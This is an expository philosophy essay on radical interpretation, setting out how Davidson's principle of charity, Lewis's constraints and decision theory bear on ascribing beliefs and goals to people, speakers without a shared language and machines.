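# How radical interpretation, charity and natural properties constrain the ascription of goals

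## What radical interpretation asks

Radical interpretation is the task of working out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings from facts that can be stated without mentioning them. Philosophers also use the name for the deeper problem of explaining what makes it true that a subject has those beliefs and desires rather than others. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis gave the problem its best-known forms in the early 1970s.

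The difficulty is that one action can fit different combinations of belief and desire. When Mary orders mushroom soup in a restaurant, the ordinary explanation is that she wants mushroom soup and believes she can get some by ordering it. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, points out on Lewis's behalf that the order is equally well explained if Mary wants a saucer of mud and believes that ordering mushroom soup will bring her one. (Lewis took the saucer of mud from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.) Either way, Mary does what a sensible person with that desire and that belief would do.

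Nobody would take the mud explanation seriously, but it is hard to say why. Further observation helps less than one might expect. If the soup arrives and Mary eats it contentedly, a defender of the mud explanation can say that she changed her mind when she saw it. If she says "I wanted mushroom soup", that remark needs explaining too, and the defender can say that perhaps she believes "mushroom soup" is the English phrase for mud. Schwarz considers the same reply in defence of ascribing an even stranger desire. Each addition makes the explanation more far-fetched, but it can still fit everything Mary did. Anyone who rejects it for being far-fetched has to explain why that counts against its truth.

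### Beliefs, desires and expected utility

Beliefs and desires are attitudes with content, which is the way the subject believes or wants things to be. A belief and a desire can have the same content. For example, Mary first wants to have soup in front of her, and some minutes later believes that she does. An interpretation of Mary is a complete assignment of beliefs and desires to her, together with meanings for her words.

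The assignment has to be complete because no belief or desire leads to action alone. In Davidson's account of action, the "primary reason" for an act is a desire paired with a belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Because behaviour depends on both, an interpreter can replace the desire with almost any other if he adjusts the belief to match, which is how the mud explanation arises.

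Mary wants some things only as a means. She wants to catch the waiter's eye because she wants to order, and she wants to order because she wants the soup. A goal is something a subject wants for its own sake. Lewis calls such wants basic desires, or basic values. A potter or a geologist could reasonably want a saucer of mud for some further purpose, but it seems absurd to want one for its own sake.

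Both attitudes also come in degrees. A degree of belief is a probability, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The strength of a desire is a utility, a number that is higher the more the subject wants the outcome. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, notes that the zero and the unit of desire are arbitrary, much as they are on a temperature scale, so only comparisons between utilities carry information. Decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, combines the two kinds of number. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the act will bring it about:

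EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

A rational agent chooses an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative.

Suppose Mary is choosing between soup and salad. She thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the kitchen will bring what she orders and a 0.1 probability that it has run out, in which case she gets nothing. Soup has a utility of 10 for her, salad 4, and nothing 0. Ordering soup then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and ordering salad has 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6, so she orders soup. Now suppose instead that mud has a utility of 10 for her and that she believes to degree 0.9 that ordering soup will bring mud. The expected utilities are still 9 and 3.6, and she still orders soup, because the calculation depends only on the probabilities and utilities, not on what the outcomes are.

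Content can be defined exactly in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is one of them. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, defines a proposition as a set of possible worlds. The proposition that Mary gets soup is the set of all worlds in which she gets soup. To believe it is to take the actual world to be in that set, and Mary's degree of belief in it is the total probability she gives to the worlds in the set.

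Defining propositions as sets of worlds frees content from any particular wording, so a subject with no language, or with a language nobody else speaks, can still have beliefs and desires. It also means that any set of worlds counts as a proposition, however miscellaneous its members. For example, one set contains just the worlds in which Mary gets soup on weekdays and mud on Sundays, and as far as set theory goes, it is as good a proposition as any other. An interpreter trying to work out what Mary wants therefore has far more candidates than people ordinarily have words for.

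Lewis came to think that sets of worlds were not quite enough, because some beliefs concern which person in the world one is. A man named Karl who has forgotten his own name might believe that he himself is a fool without believing that Karl is a fool. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, the content of such a belief is a property, being a fool, which the believer ascribes to himself. Sets of worlds are enough for the example of Mary's lunch, but the amendment is useful for asking which properties are suited to being thought about or wanted.

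### Finding out and making true

How someone could find out what Mary wants is a different question from what makes it true that she wants it. Someone at the next table could watch her, ask her, or find out what she ordered last week, and might still be wrong about whether she wants soup. Similarly, a nurse finds out that a patient has a fever by reading a thermometer, but the heat of the patient's body makes it true, and would do so even if nobody had ever made a thermometer.

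Lewis asks what makes an ascription of attitudes true. He starts from the whole truth about a man named Karl as a physical system: how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, and the masses and charges of the particles that compose him. These facts include Karl's physical history and the causal and counterfactual dependences among the physical facts, such as how his body would have moved if different light had struck his eyes. None of them is described in terms of beliefs, desires or meanings. From these facts, Lewis wants to determine Karl's attitudes, both as we would express them and as Karl would, and the meanings of Karl's sentences.

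Lewis asks, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He imagines a "mighty knower", who has every physical fact about Karl and works out Karl's mind from them, only to dramatise the question. No real investigator could have so much information about anyone, and Lewis does not suppose that one could. Investigators have incomplete data and limited patience and memory, but he sets these limits aside as irrelevant to his topic.

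This makes the mud explanation a more serious problem than a doubt about evidence, such as whether Mary has an odd taste which she conceals. Suppose the mighty knower has every physical fact about Mary and knows how beliefs and desires combine to produce action, but still cannot rule out the mud explanation. He has no more physical evidence to collect. If Mary nevertheless wants soup and not mud, the account of what makes her want it is incomplete.

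In posing his question, Lewis openly assumes that the physical facts settle the mental facts so far as anything does, so two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean. He calls this "a sort of minimal materialism". It is minimal in two ways. If Karl had an astral body, its physics would count among the physical facts. And the physical facts could determine Karl's desires even if nobody could ever describe those desires in the vocabulary of physics. Where the physical facts leave a point open, Lewis holds that it is indeterminate, with no further truth about Karl to discover.

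### From Quine to Lewis

The problem began as one about language. In 1960 Davidson's teacher, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, described a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary or interpreter. Quine called this radical translation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the scenario. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a hypothesis, and tests it by saying "Gavagai?" on other occasions to see whether the speaker assents or dissents. The speaker assents when another rabbit appears and dissents when an owl does, so the hypothesis passes the test.

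A second translator has written down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", and his hypothesis passes all the same tests, because whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of one. A translation in terms of brief temporal stages of rabbits passes them too. These translations assign different referents to the word, yet the speaker's assents and dissents support them all equally. Quine held that there is nothing to linguistic meaning beyond what observable behaviour can reveal. He concluded that no fact makes one of the translations correct, so even a translator who knew everything would find no determinate reference.

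The example of Mary's mud has the same structure as Quine's example of rabbit parts, except that the mud explanation is a rival account of what a person wants rather than a rival translation of a word. It would arise even if Mary never spoke.

Davidson widened Quine's task. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), the best-known statement of the project, the interpreter has to construct a theory that gives the meaning of every sentence the speaker could utter. A speaker's assent to a sentence depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter cannot work out either without knowing the other. Davidson addressed this problem with a principle of charity, under which the interpreter takes the speaker to be consistent and mostly right. He expected some indeterminacy to remain.

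Lewis treats Davidson's problem as part of a larger one. As he describes it, Davidson takes as given which sentences Karl believes, and solves for what those sentences mean and what Karl thereby believes. Lewis takes nothing mental as given. He also gives less weight to language than Davidson does. He is inclined to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating Karl's speech as more behaviour to explain, and then derive the meanings of Karl's words from them. He proposes six principles for choosing among possible interpretations of Karl, and regards them as a systematic statement of what common sense already assumes about people.

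Lewis was also more hopeful than Quine about the outcome. He conceded that some indeterminacy was hard to deny, such as in the meanings of the parts of sentences, or in the desires of someone as confused as a compulsive thief. But he held, as an article of faith he labelled "Credo", that two conflicting interpretations of someone's beliefs and desires could not both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that two such interpretations could satisfy all the known constraints, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found every constraint.

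### Interpretationism

Lewis's answer is a version of interpretationism, the view that having certain beliefs and desires consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. Mary wants soup if the interpretation that best satisfies the constraints assigns her a desire for soup. Nobody has to carry out the interpretation for this to be true, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water.

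By 1983 Lewis had qualified his account to say that the best interpretation is a scheme for a whole kind of creature. The scheme assigns attitudes to physical states, and it need not fit each individual perfectly. Lewis compares a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in a register because of the part that state plays in how the 58C works. A defective 58C in the same state also has that number in the register, even though the state does not play its usual part there. Likewise, Karl may want fame because he is in a state that, in humans generally, is best interpreted as the desire for fame, although his own conduct alone would not support the ascription. The best scheme, Lewis writes, is "ipso facto correct". If several schemes tie for best and disagree about Karl, then what he wants is to that extent indeterminate.

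An interpretationist of Lewis's sort thinks it is literally true that someone desires soup and false that they desire mud, and so has to explain what makes the difference. This view is easily confused with the view that goals are a useful fiction. A gardener may say that a vine wants the light, and predict quite well where it will grow, without supposing that the vine literally wants anything. Someone who took the same attitude to people would treat talk of desires as a tool for prediction. They would have no reason except convenience to ascribe a desire for soup rather than mud, and no difference in truth to explain.

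Interpretationism also differs from the view that a desire is a sentence stored inside the subject in an inner "language of thought". Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, agrees with defenders of that view that beliefs and desires are real inner states which cause behaviour. But he is a realist about whole systems of belief and desire, and leaves open whether such systems divide into separate sentences. A person's beliefs about Melbourne, for example, may be more like a map, which can show the suburb of Collingwood to the east of Fitzroy without any one piece of it being the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. For Lewis, the inner state gets its content chiefly from the behaviour it is apt to cause. The state is the system of beliefs and desires that makes best sense of that behaviour.

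Discovering inner sentences would not rule out the interpretation on which Mary wants mud. If a neuroscientist found an inscription in Mary's desire box and traced its effects all the way to her order, he would still have to say what makes the inscription mean soup. Defenders of the inner language usually appeal to causal links between its words and things outside the head. That is a serious proposal about what fixes content, a question that the inner sentences alone do not settle.

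To be correct, an interpretation of Mary must do more than fit her evidence and behaviour, because absurd interpretations can fit them too. Lewis argued in 1983, in a passage that Weatherson quotes at length in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, that any interpretation which fits the subject can be turned into a perverse one which fits just as well. Something else has to rule out the interpretation on which Mary wants mud. It might be the interpreter's own sense of what is worth wanting, since Lewis first explains charity by saying that Karl ought to desire what we desire, or what we would have desired in his place. But then an interpreter with a taste for mud might reach a different verdict about Mary from the same facts, and what Mary wants would seem to depend on who is interpreting her. Alternatively, some contents may be better suited than others to being wanted,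 whatever any interpreter prefers, in which case we need an account of what makes them so.

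## Davidson's principle of charity

Asking Mary what she wanted did not rule out the mud explanation, because its defender could reinterpret her answer along with her desire. Davidson saw a similar circle in interpreting any speaker, since an interpreter needs to know the speaker's beliefs to work out what her words mean, and what her words mean to work out her beliefs. His solution, which Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas quote in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, is to find a method for "holding one factor steady while the other is studied". He holds belief steady by assuming from the outset that the speaker is mostly right.

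### From sentences to a theory of truth

Suppose an interpreter meets Ona, whose language no outsider knows. His first evidence is an attitude that Davidson calls holding true, which is accepting a sentence as true, whatever it means. Because this is a mental attitude, Davidson starts with more than the purely physical facts Lewis allows himself. But the interpreter can often detect it without knowing what the sentence means or what Ona believes in accepting it. Siantonas (2023) explains in *Knowledge and Content* that the interpreter provisionally treats what people say as sincere assertion, then watches for signs to the contrary. If Ona's listeners laugh, she may have been joking. If they contradict her and she angrily repeats herself, she probably holds the sentence true.

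Ona often says "Kelo varn". She says it, or nods when someone else does, when the ferry is at the dock, and she shakes her head at it when the dock is empty. After enough observations the interpreter concludes that Ona holds "Kelo varn" true when, and only when, she can see the ferry at the dock. So far he has only a regularity connecting an attitude with events in the harbour. Now he applies charity. If Ona is usually right about such things, then the sentence is usually true in the circumstances in which she holds it true. He therefore adopts a hypothesis about its meaning:

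"Kelo varn", spoken by Ona at time t, is true if and only if the ferry is at the dock at t.

Philosophers call a statement of this form a T-sentence. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski used such statements in the 1930s to define truth for formal languages. He assumed that the right-hand side translated the sentence on the left, and so used meaning to explain truth. Davidson instead took truth as the basic notion and used it to explain meaning.

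A list of T-sentences would not be enough, because Ona can understand sentences she has never heard. The interpreter needs a theory of truth for her language, which is a finite set of axioms that yield a T-sentence for every sentence she could utter. He notices that Ona accepts "Brosk varn" when the coal barge is at the dock, and "Kelo sumi" when the ferry is moving. He proposes that "kelo" refers to the ferry and "brosk" to the barge, and that "varn" applies to whatever is at the dock and "sumi" to whatever is moving. He also proposes that a name followed by one of these predicates makes a sentence that is true if the predicate applies to the thing named. These axioms yield the T-sentence for "Kelo varn". They also yield one for "Brosk sumi", which he has never heard, so he can wait for the barge to leave and see whether Ona accepts "Brosk sumi" then.

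Then, one foggy morning, Ona says "Kelo varn" when the only vessel at the dock is the barge. The interpreter could avoid ascribing an error to her by changing an axiom, so that "kelo" refers to the barge in fog and to the ferry otherwise. Or he could keep the axiom and ascribe a false belief to her, which the poor visibility would explain. When Ona walks closer and takes her remark back while the fog remains, he has good reason to ascribe the false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the interpreter as continuing in this way, using beliefs to correct meanings and meanings to correct beliefs, until the two reach an equilibrium.

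Truth can seem too coarse a test of meaning. Snow is white and grass is green, so "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is a true statement about German, but it gets the meaning wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies by Davidson. First, a theory that yielded this T-sentence would need strange axioms, which would give wrong results for other sentences, such as "Das ist Schnee" said by a German speaker pointing at snow. Second, T-sentences are meant to be laws, so they must also hold in circumstances that never arise. If snow were black and grass still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, so this T-sentence would fail.

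These replies deal with the grass example, but Siantonas mentions a harder case. Whenever it is raining, it is also true that it is raining and that the present hour will last sixty minutes. An interpreter could similarly decide that "varn" applies to whatever is at the dock while hours last sixty minutes. No possible situation would show him wrong, and the odd axiom would cause no trouble elsewhere. Siantonas suggests that any regularity might be enough to start the theory, or that the interpreter might favour conditions likely to be salient to the speaker. The second suggestion seems right, but it requires a ranking of conditions that the assumption of mostly true belief does not supply. Lewis later looked to natural properties for such a ranking.

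### Why charity is not a courtesy

Charity combines two assumptions. The first, coherence, is that the subject is largely consistent. The interpreter relies on it when he looks for logical words. Suppose that adding "ne" to a sentence always reverses whether Ona accepts or rejects it. He can take "ne" to mean "not", but only by assuming that she does not regularly accept both a sentence and its negation. The second assumption, correspondence, is that the subject is largely right about her surroundings, and that in the simplest cases her beliefs are about the things that cause them. The interpreter used this assumption to work out the meaning of "Kelo varn" from events in the harbour. He needs both assumptions because a subject's beliefs could be consistent but entirely false, or she could be right about everything in view and still draw absurd conclusions from it.

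By 1973 Davidson wrote of optimising agreement rather than maximising it, because he wanted the interpreter to do more than count truths. In an essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he says that agreement about laws and regularities usually matters more than agreement about particular cases, and that agreement about what anyone can observe matters more than agreement about what is hidden or inferred. An interpreter should also allow for the subject's position and her other beliefs. For example, someone who does not know that dogs bark may fail to realise, on a dark night, that there is a dog in front of her. Davidson admitted that he could not make these principles precise.

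Davidson argued that charity is a condition of having beliefs at all, so an interpreter cannot treat it as an optional kindness. He starts from the idea that a belief is the belief it is because of its connections with other beliefs and with the world. Siantonas gives the example of a woman who says that there is milk in the fridge. She may be wrong about the milk. But if she does not believe that there is a fridge in the house, or that fridges are cold, it is hard to see why anyone should think she is talking about a fridge.

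The same is true of logical connections. Davidson says that if we are certain someone believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, we are probably wrong to interpret another of her remarks as meaning that Tahiti is west of Honolulu. He bases this on the idea that a belief without the usual logical connections would not be that belief, not on a statistical finding that people seldom contradict themselves.

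It follows that a mistake requires a background of true beliefs. When Ona mistakes the barge for the ferry, her mistake is about the ferry only because she is right about enough other things, such as what the ferry looks like and where it docks. An interpretation on which she was wrong or inconsistent about nearly everything would undermine itself, because it would remove the connections by which her beliefs are about ferries, docks or anything else in particular.

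So far, this might show only that nobody could recognise a believer who was wrong about everything. To conclude that no such believer could exist, Davidson also needs the premise that there is nothing more to having a belief than what an ideal interpreter could discover. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds something like this "bold conjecture" in both Davidson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and describes it as the claim that we can know a priori that there is no gap between our best judgements of someone's beliefs and desires and the truth about them. Anyone who thinks a real mind could be permanently beyond interpretation will reject this premise.

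Even with it, the argument supports weaker conclusions than Davidson sometimes drew from it. In 1975 he doubted whether anyone had ever really believed that the earth is flat, since people so wrong about the earth might not have been thinking about the earth. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against several philosophers who apparently did believe it was flat. Siding with Aristotle seems natural to me, since those philosophers presumably knew that the earth was what they walked on and grew their food in.

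### Reasonable mistakes and brains in vats

Siantonas recounts a case from Richard Grandy's 1973 paper *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* that tells against simply maximising truth. At a party, Paul looks at a man with a martini and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. That man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher with a martini happens to be out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who wanted to make as many of Paul's statements true as possible would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. But Paul is talking about the man in front of him, and is wrong. He has never seen or heard of the man in the garden, and it would be absurd to credit him with a truth he had no way of knowing.

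Grandy proposed to replace charity with a principle of humanity, under which we interpret other people on the model of ourselves. If we would have made a certain mistake in someone's place, we should be willing to ascribe it to them. Grandy thought the main purpose of translation was to predict what people will do, and humanity suits that purpose because we can predict others by imagining what we would do in their position. The principle therefore applies to desires as well as beliefs. Siantonas gives the example of a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but fears looking clumsy. We can guess that he will dance. If a translation instead ascribes to him a desire to dance with an abacus and a belief that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal, we have no idea what he will do next. Grandy would call that translation useless, but interpretationists want to go further and call it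 false.

Davidson could accept most of this. His 1973 paper already allowed for intelligible error, and he later wrote that the easiest errors to allow for are "those we realize we might have made" in the other person's position. Paul's error is of this kind. But Davidson starts from truth and makes allowances for error, whereas Grandy starts from what it would be reasonable to think. Grandy's starting point carries over more easily to goals, because it is fairly clear what someone with Mary's life might reasonably want for lunch but much less clear what it would mean for her desire to be true.

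Colin McGinn raised a deeper objection in a 1986 paper. He imagines a brain in a vat, fed with artificial signals and connected to a device that turns its neural activity into speech. Whenever it says "There is a round red thing before me", there is no such thing before it, but an electrode is sending a certain voltage into its occipital lobe. Davidson recommends taking a sentence to be true in the circumstances in which the subject holds it true. If we do, we must conclude that the brain's sentence is about the electrode, and is true. McGinn finds this incredible, because the brain could have a twin in an ordinary body, with all the same neurons firing, and the twin would plainly be thinking about round red things. He accepts that content depends partly on things outside the head, but not to this extent.

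His own method is to infer a subject's experiences from its perceptual system, and then assume that the subject trusts them. The brain in the vat has an experience as of something round and red, trusts it, and is mistaken. An interpreter could therefore find that a subject's beliefs about its surroundings are mostly false.

Davidson's view of content commits him to a different account of the twins. He held that nobody can think about stars, squid or sawdust unless the thought somehow traces back causally to samples of them. He applied this even to an exact physical duplicate of himself, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. The duplicate would answer questions in what sounded like English and seem to recognise Davidson's friends, but it would have no thoughts, because it had no history. A brain that had always been in a vat would likewise have no ordinary thoughts about red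 things, however closely it resembled its twin. But a brain that scientists moved from an ordinary body to a vat last week would have the right kind of history, and could presumably now be wrong about almost everything around it. So Davidson's requirement seems to allow a good deal of error about the present.

Many readers will find the verdict on the duplicate harder to believe than anything McGinn says. But McGinn starts by attributing to the brain experiences of redness and roundness, which already have content. If the aim is to explain where content comes from, he has assumed part of what he needs to explain.

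### Recovering wants and meanings together

We can know that Ona holds "Kelo varn" true without knowing whether she hopes for the ferry or dreads it. Davidson came to think that a complete theory had to recover desires along with beliefs and meanings. He had worked on decision theory in the 1950s, and Lepore and Ludwig trace his approach to meaning partly to that work in *Davidson*. He had learned from it how much structure one could get by placing a few formal conditions on a simple attitude.

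Decision theory has a similar circle, because utilities and probabilities jointly determine a choice. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey had shown how to separate the two using choices alone. Suppose an agent prefers a horse to a cow, and doesn't care how a certain coin lands apart from what she gets as a result. If she is indifferent between a bet that gives her the horse on heads and the cow on tails and a bet that gives her the reverse, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Her choices among further bets on that coin can then be used to measure how much she values other things, and those values can be used to work out how likely she thinks other events are.

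However, an experimenter who offers wagers has to describe them, and assumes that the subject understands the descriptions the same way. Davidson wanted to do without that assumption. In his unified theory, first published in 1980, the basic evidence is that the agent prefers one sentence to be true rather than another, and the interpreter does not yet know what either sentence means. He could not use Ramsey's wagers, because nobody can tell that a sentence describes a wager before interpreting it. Instead he adapted Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which does not need wagers.

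Jeffrey's central principle concerns two sentences that cannot both be true. The desirability of "one or the other" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. A sentence s and its negation are such a pair, and "s or not-s" is certain to be true. Nobody cares whether a certainty comes true, so we can give it a desirability of zero. Then:

0 = prob(s) × des(s) + prob(not-s) × des(not-s)

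Since the two probabilities add up to 1, it follows that:

prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not-s))

Suppose "Kelo varn" has a desirability of 6 for Ona and its negation has a desirability of −2. Then the probability she gives to "Kelo varn" is 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter. She thinks the ferry is unlikely to come, so its arrival would be much better than she expects and its absence only slightly worse.

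To use the formula, the interpreter must know which sentence is the negation of which. Davidson showed that the interpreter can work this out from preferences too. Under Jeffrey's principle, a sentence and its negation cannot both be better than a certainty, or both be worse. Davidson used this to state a pattern of preferences involving an unknown word that joins two sentences. If the pattern holds throughout the language, and the compounds made by joining a sentence to itself are not all equally desirable, the word must mean "not both". Logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" from "not both" alone. For example, "not both p and p" means "not p".

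Once the interpreter has found these words, he can use Ona's preferences to assign probabilities and desirabilities to all her sentences, though not uniquely. To work out what the sentences mean, he then observes which events raise or lower her confidence in "Kelo varn", and which sentences she treats as evidence for which others. Davidson wanted to show that someone could in principle work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together, without assuming any of them. He did not think anyone actually learns a language this way.

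### What this implies for goals

The formal part of the theory places almost no limit on what Ona may want. Davidson says that it requires an agent to be rational in how his values fit with one another and with his beliefs, "not in his particular and ultimate values". An agent who prefers mud to soup, soup to salad and mud to salad meets this requirement.

Davidson therefore recognised a second pressure on the interpretation of desires, towards agreement with the interpreter's own. The interpreter presumes that similar causes lead to similar evaluations in both people. This presumption is weaker than the presumption of agreement in belief, and other considerations often override it. Davidson thought disagreement about general principles of value was usually harder to understand than disagreement about particular acts and events.

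He defended this second pressure in much the same way as charity about belief. An interpreter describes Mary's desires in his own sentences, which get their meaning from their role in his thoughts, feelings and behaviour. If he says that Mary wants mud, then what she wants should play roughly the role in her life that mud plays in his. But on the mud explanation, Mary orders what she wants in restaurants, eats it with a spoon and recommends it to friends. As a defender of this explanation fits it to more of her behaviour, he has less reason to use the word "mud".

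This seems to me a good reply to the saucer of mud, but it works less well against a goal that differs only slightly from an ordinary one. Suppose someone proposes that Ona wants the ferry to arrive safely, except on the first Tuesday after an eclipse. This goal could play almost the same role in her life as the ordinary one. The interpreter can still reject it because his own values contain no such exception, but then the result depends heavily on his values. Davidson denied that this made it subjective. He thought we could accuse an interpreter of distorting Ona's desires only if we had some other idea of what they were "really" like, and that we had none. Davidson could add that two interpreters who understand each other must already share most of their values. That would limit how much their interpretations of Ona could differ, but they might still disagree about the eclipse.

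### Indeterminacy and temperature scales

Rawling notes that, on Davidson's view, infinitely many interpretations may respect charity and account for the behaviour. Quine had concluded from similar arguments that there was no fact about what people mean. Davidson instead compared interpretation to measurement. If one thermometer reads 20 degrees Celsius and another reads 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the room still has a temperature, and the two scales describe the same pattern in different numbers. Similarly, Davidson held that what is real in meaning and belief is the pattern that all adequate interpretations share.

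Some of the indeterminacy in the unified theory, however, goes further than a choice of units such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, which always agree about which of two days was warmer. In Ona's case, we can multiply the probability of each sentence by 1 + 0.3 times its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. The probability that the ferry is in then rises from 0.25 to 0.7. Its desirability falls from 6 to about 2.1, and that of its absence from −2 to −5. The new figures still satisfy Jeffrey's principle and rank all her sentences in the same order, provided no sentence started with a desirability of about −3.3 or lower. On the first interpretation, Ona doubts that the ferry is in and would be delighted to be wrong, while on the second she expects it to be in and would be badly disappointed by its absence.

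Davidson knew that Jeffrey's theory left probabilities and utilities less determinate than Ramsey's did. He thought this appropriate, because an interpreter can likewise assign different meanings to someone's words if he adjusts the beliefs he ascribes to her to compensate. Charity can narrow the choice of interpretations. If Ona is looking straight at the ferry in good light, an interpretation on which she thinks it is probably not there is a bad one. But where the circumstances do not indicate what she ought to believe, her preferences among sentences may not determine how strongly she wants something.

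### Machines and creatures without speech

Davidson discussed machines in *Turing's Test* (1990). In the test that Alan Turing had proposed forty years earlier, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objected that the interrogator sees too little outward behaviour, though he did not mind that the test looks only at behaviour. He also had no objection to the idea of thinking machines. If a friend turned out to be made of silicon, he wrote, he would change his mind about what people can be made of, not about whether his friend was a person.

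Suppose the computer gives sensible answers in good English. The answers must depend on somebody's knowledge of English and of the world, but that knowledge might be the programmer's. To find out whether the computer itself means anything, the interrogator would have to see how its words are connected with things they can both observe, so Davidson would put the machine where the interrogator can see it. Correct responses would still not be enough, because a computer with a camera might produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog appeared only because someone had built it to. Davidson thought it could mean dog only if it had a suitable history of dealings with dogs. He concluded that an artefact thinks only if a human interpreter could understand its thinking, which requires it to have such a history and to resemble a person physically in important ways. Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts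 that causal contact with a thing is sometimes part of having a concept of it, but argues that Davidson's conclusion about Turing's machine does not follow.

In a companion essay from the same year, Davidson applied similar reasoning to goals. He thought it was a metaphor to say that a chess computer wants to win. Wanting to win at chess requires understanding what winning is in general, which involves understanding what rules and games are, and that people may do some things for their own sake. Ordinary desires also compete with one another and weaken when repeatedly frustrated. Davidson concluded that having one desire requires having many. Until a system has a rich network of beliefs and desires, ends and strategies may be "represented in the system", but we cannot interpret the system as having them. Reading its program would not settle whether it has them, because the program specifies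 how the machine handles symbols, not what the symbols mean to it.

He also held that only creatures that communicate can think. He argued that a creature can believe something only if it understands that it could be mistaken, and so has the idea of a truth that does not depend on what it thinks. He believed that a creature could acquire this idea only by communicating with others about a world they share. Animals without language can skilfully navigate and tell things apart, but he did not count these abilities as thought. The first step in the argument is open to doubt, because a cat that looks for food in one cupboard, finds none and tries the next seems to have corrected a belief, although it may have no idea of what a mistake is.

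This makes it hard to apply Davidson's method to anything that acts but does not speak. A crow that chooses between two covered dishes has preferences of some sort, but it does not hold any sentence true or prefer one sentence to another. If it always picks the dish with meat, an observer might say that it wants meat, the dish its keeper touched last, or whatever smells strongest. He can rearrange the dishes to test these possibilities, but he will have supplied each new description of what the crow is choosing. Davidson would say that the crow has no desires in the full sense, so there is nothing further to find out. Lewis, who thought that Davidson relied too much on speech, wanted an account that could start from everything a creature does.

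## Lewis's constraints on interpreting a person

Lewis begins with the physical facts about Karl, which cover what goes on inside him as well as his behaviour. They include facts about how his insides are organised, such as, perhaps, that bright light puts him in some state or other that makes his eyes close.

Lewis asks for Karl's attitudes both as we would express them and as Karl would, because someone could know them in one form and not in the other. We may know that Karl believes that snow is white without knowing whether he could express this belief by saying "ownsnay isyay itewhay", Lewis's Pig Latin example of a foreign language. Or we may know that Karl accepts that sentence without knowing what he believes in accepting it. Davidson's interpreter is in much the same position when he can tell that Ona holds "Kelo varn" true but does not yet know what it means.

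Davidson's evidence includes the speaker's attitude of holding sentences true, but is otherwise limited to what an observer could notice about her and her surroundings. Lewis includes every physical fact, even hidden ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Lewis closer to Quine on this point because both ask what the physical facts can determine, although Quine counted only a speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour. Lewis can therefore ask most of the same questions about a crow as about Karl, leaving out those about language.

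### Rationalization and Charity

Lewis proposes six principles for determining Karl's mental states from the physical facts. Rationalization and Charity settle what Karl wants, and the other four mainly concern his language.

Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make it a good thing for his arm to go up then. Lewis states this in terms of expected utility. If we list the ways Karl might behave at a given moment so that exactly one of them must happen, a correct interpretation should assign the one that does happen an expected utility at least as high as that of any other on the list.

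Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean bodily movement. Karl's fingers moving along certain paths is behaviour, but his signing a cheque is not, because signing a cheque involves intentions that the interpreter has yet to discover. By 1994 Lewis saw a difficulty with this, because he wanted to capture how ordinary people understand one another, and they do not know the angle of a footballer's knee. He suggested a third kind of description. When you kick a ball to a teammate, your body moves in such a way that, if there were a ball in front of you and a teammate some distance away, the ball would come within the teammate's reach. Anyone can recognise that this is correct, and it assumes nothing about your mind, since it could be equally true of a mindless contraption thrashing about in free fall.

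Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. A crude version would simply ascribe our own beliefs and desires to him. Like Grandy, Lewis prefers to allow for the life Karl has led, including the mistakes we would have made on his evidence. He therefore looks for an inductive method, which is a way of forming beliefs from evidence, and a system of basic values that Karl could share with us:

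shared method + our evidence → roughly our beliefs
shared method + Karl's evidence → roughly Karl's beliefs
shared values + our beliefs → roughly our desires
shared values + Karl's beliefs → roughly Karl's desires

If Karl eats chalk, the interpreter should look for a belief that would make us want chalk too. If Karl has heartburn, and his grandmother told him that chalk cures it, he can want chalk while valuing comfort just as we do. But Lewis accepts that training can also affect a person's method and values themselves. Karl may or may not have learned to avoid hasty generalisations, or to like raw eel. Common sense does not tell us exactly how training has these effects, so Lewis leaves them out of the formula and asks only for a rough match between Karl and us.

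Rationalization alone would allow us to interpret Mary as wanting mud and believing that ordering soup will bring it. Charity counts against both the belief and the desire. Mary has presumably eaten in restaurants before, and someone who learns from experience as we do would not conclude from those meals that ordering soup brings mud. A basic desire for mud is also not among the values we share.

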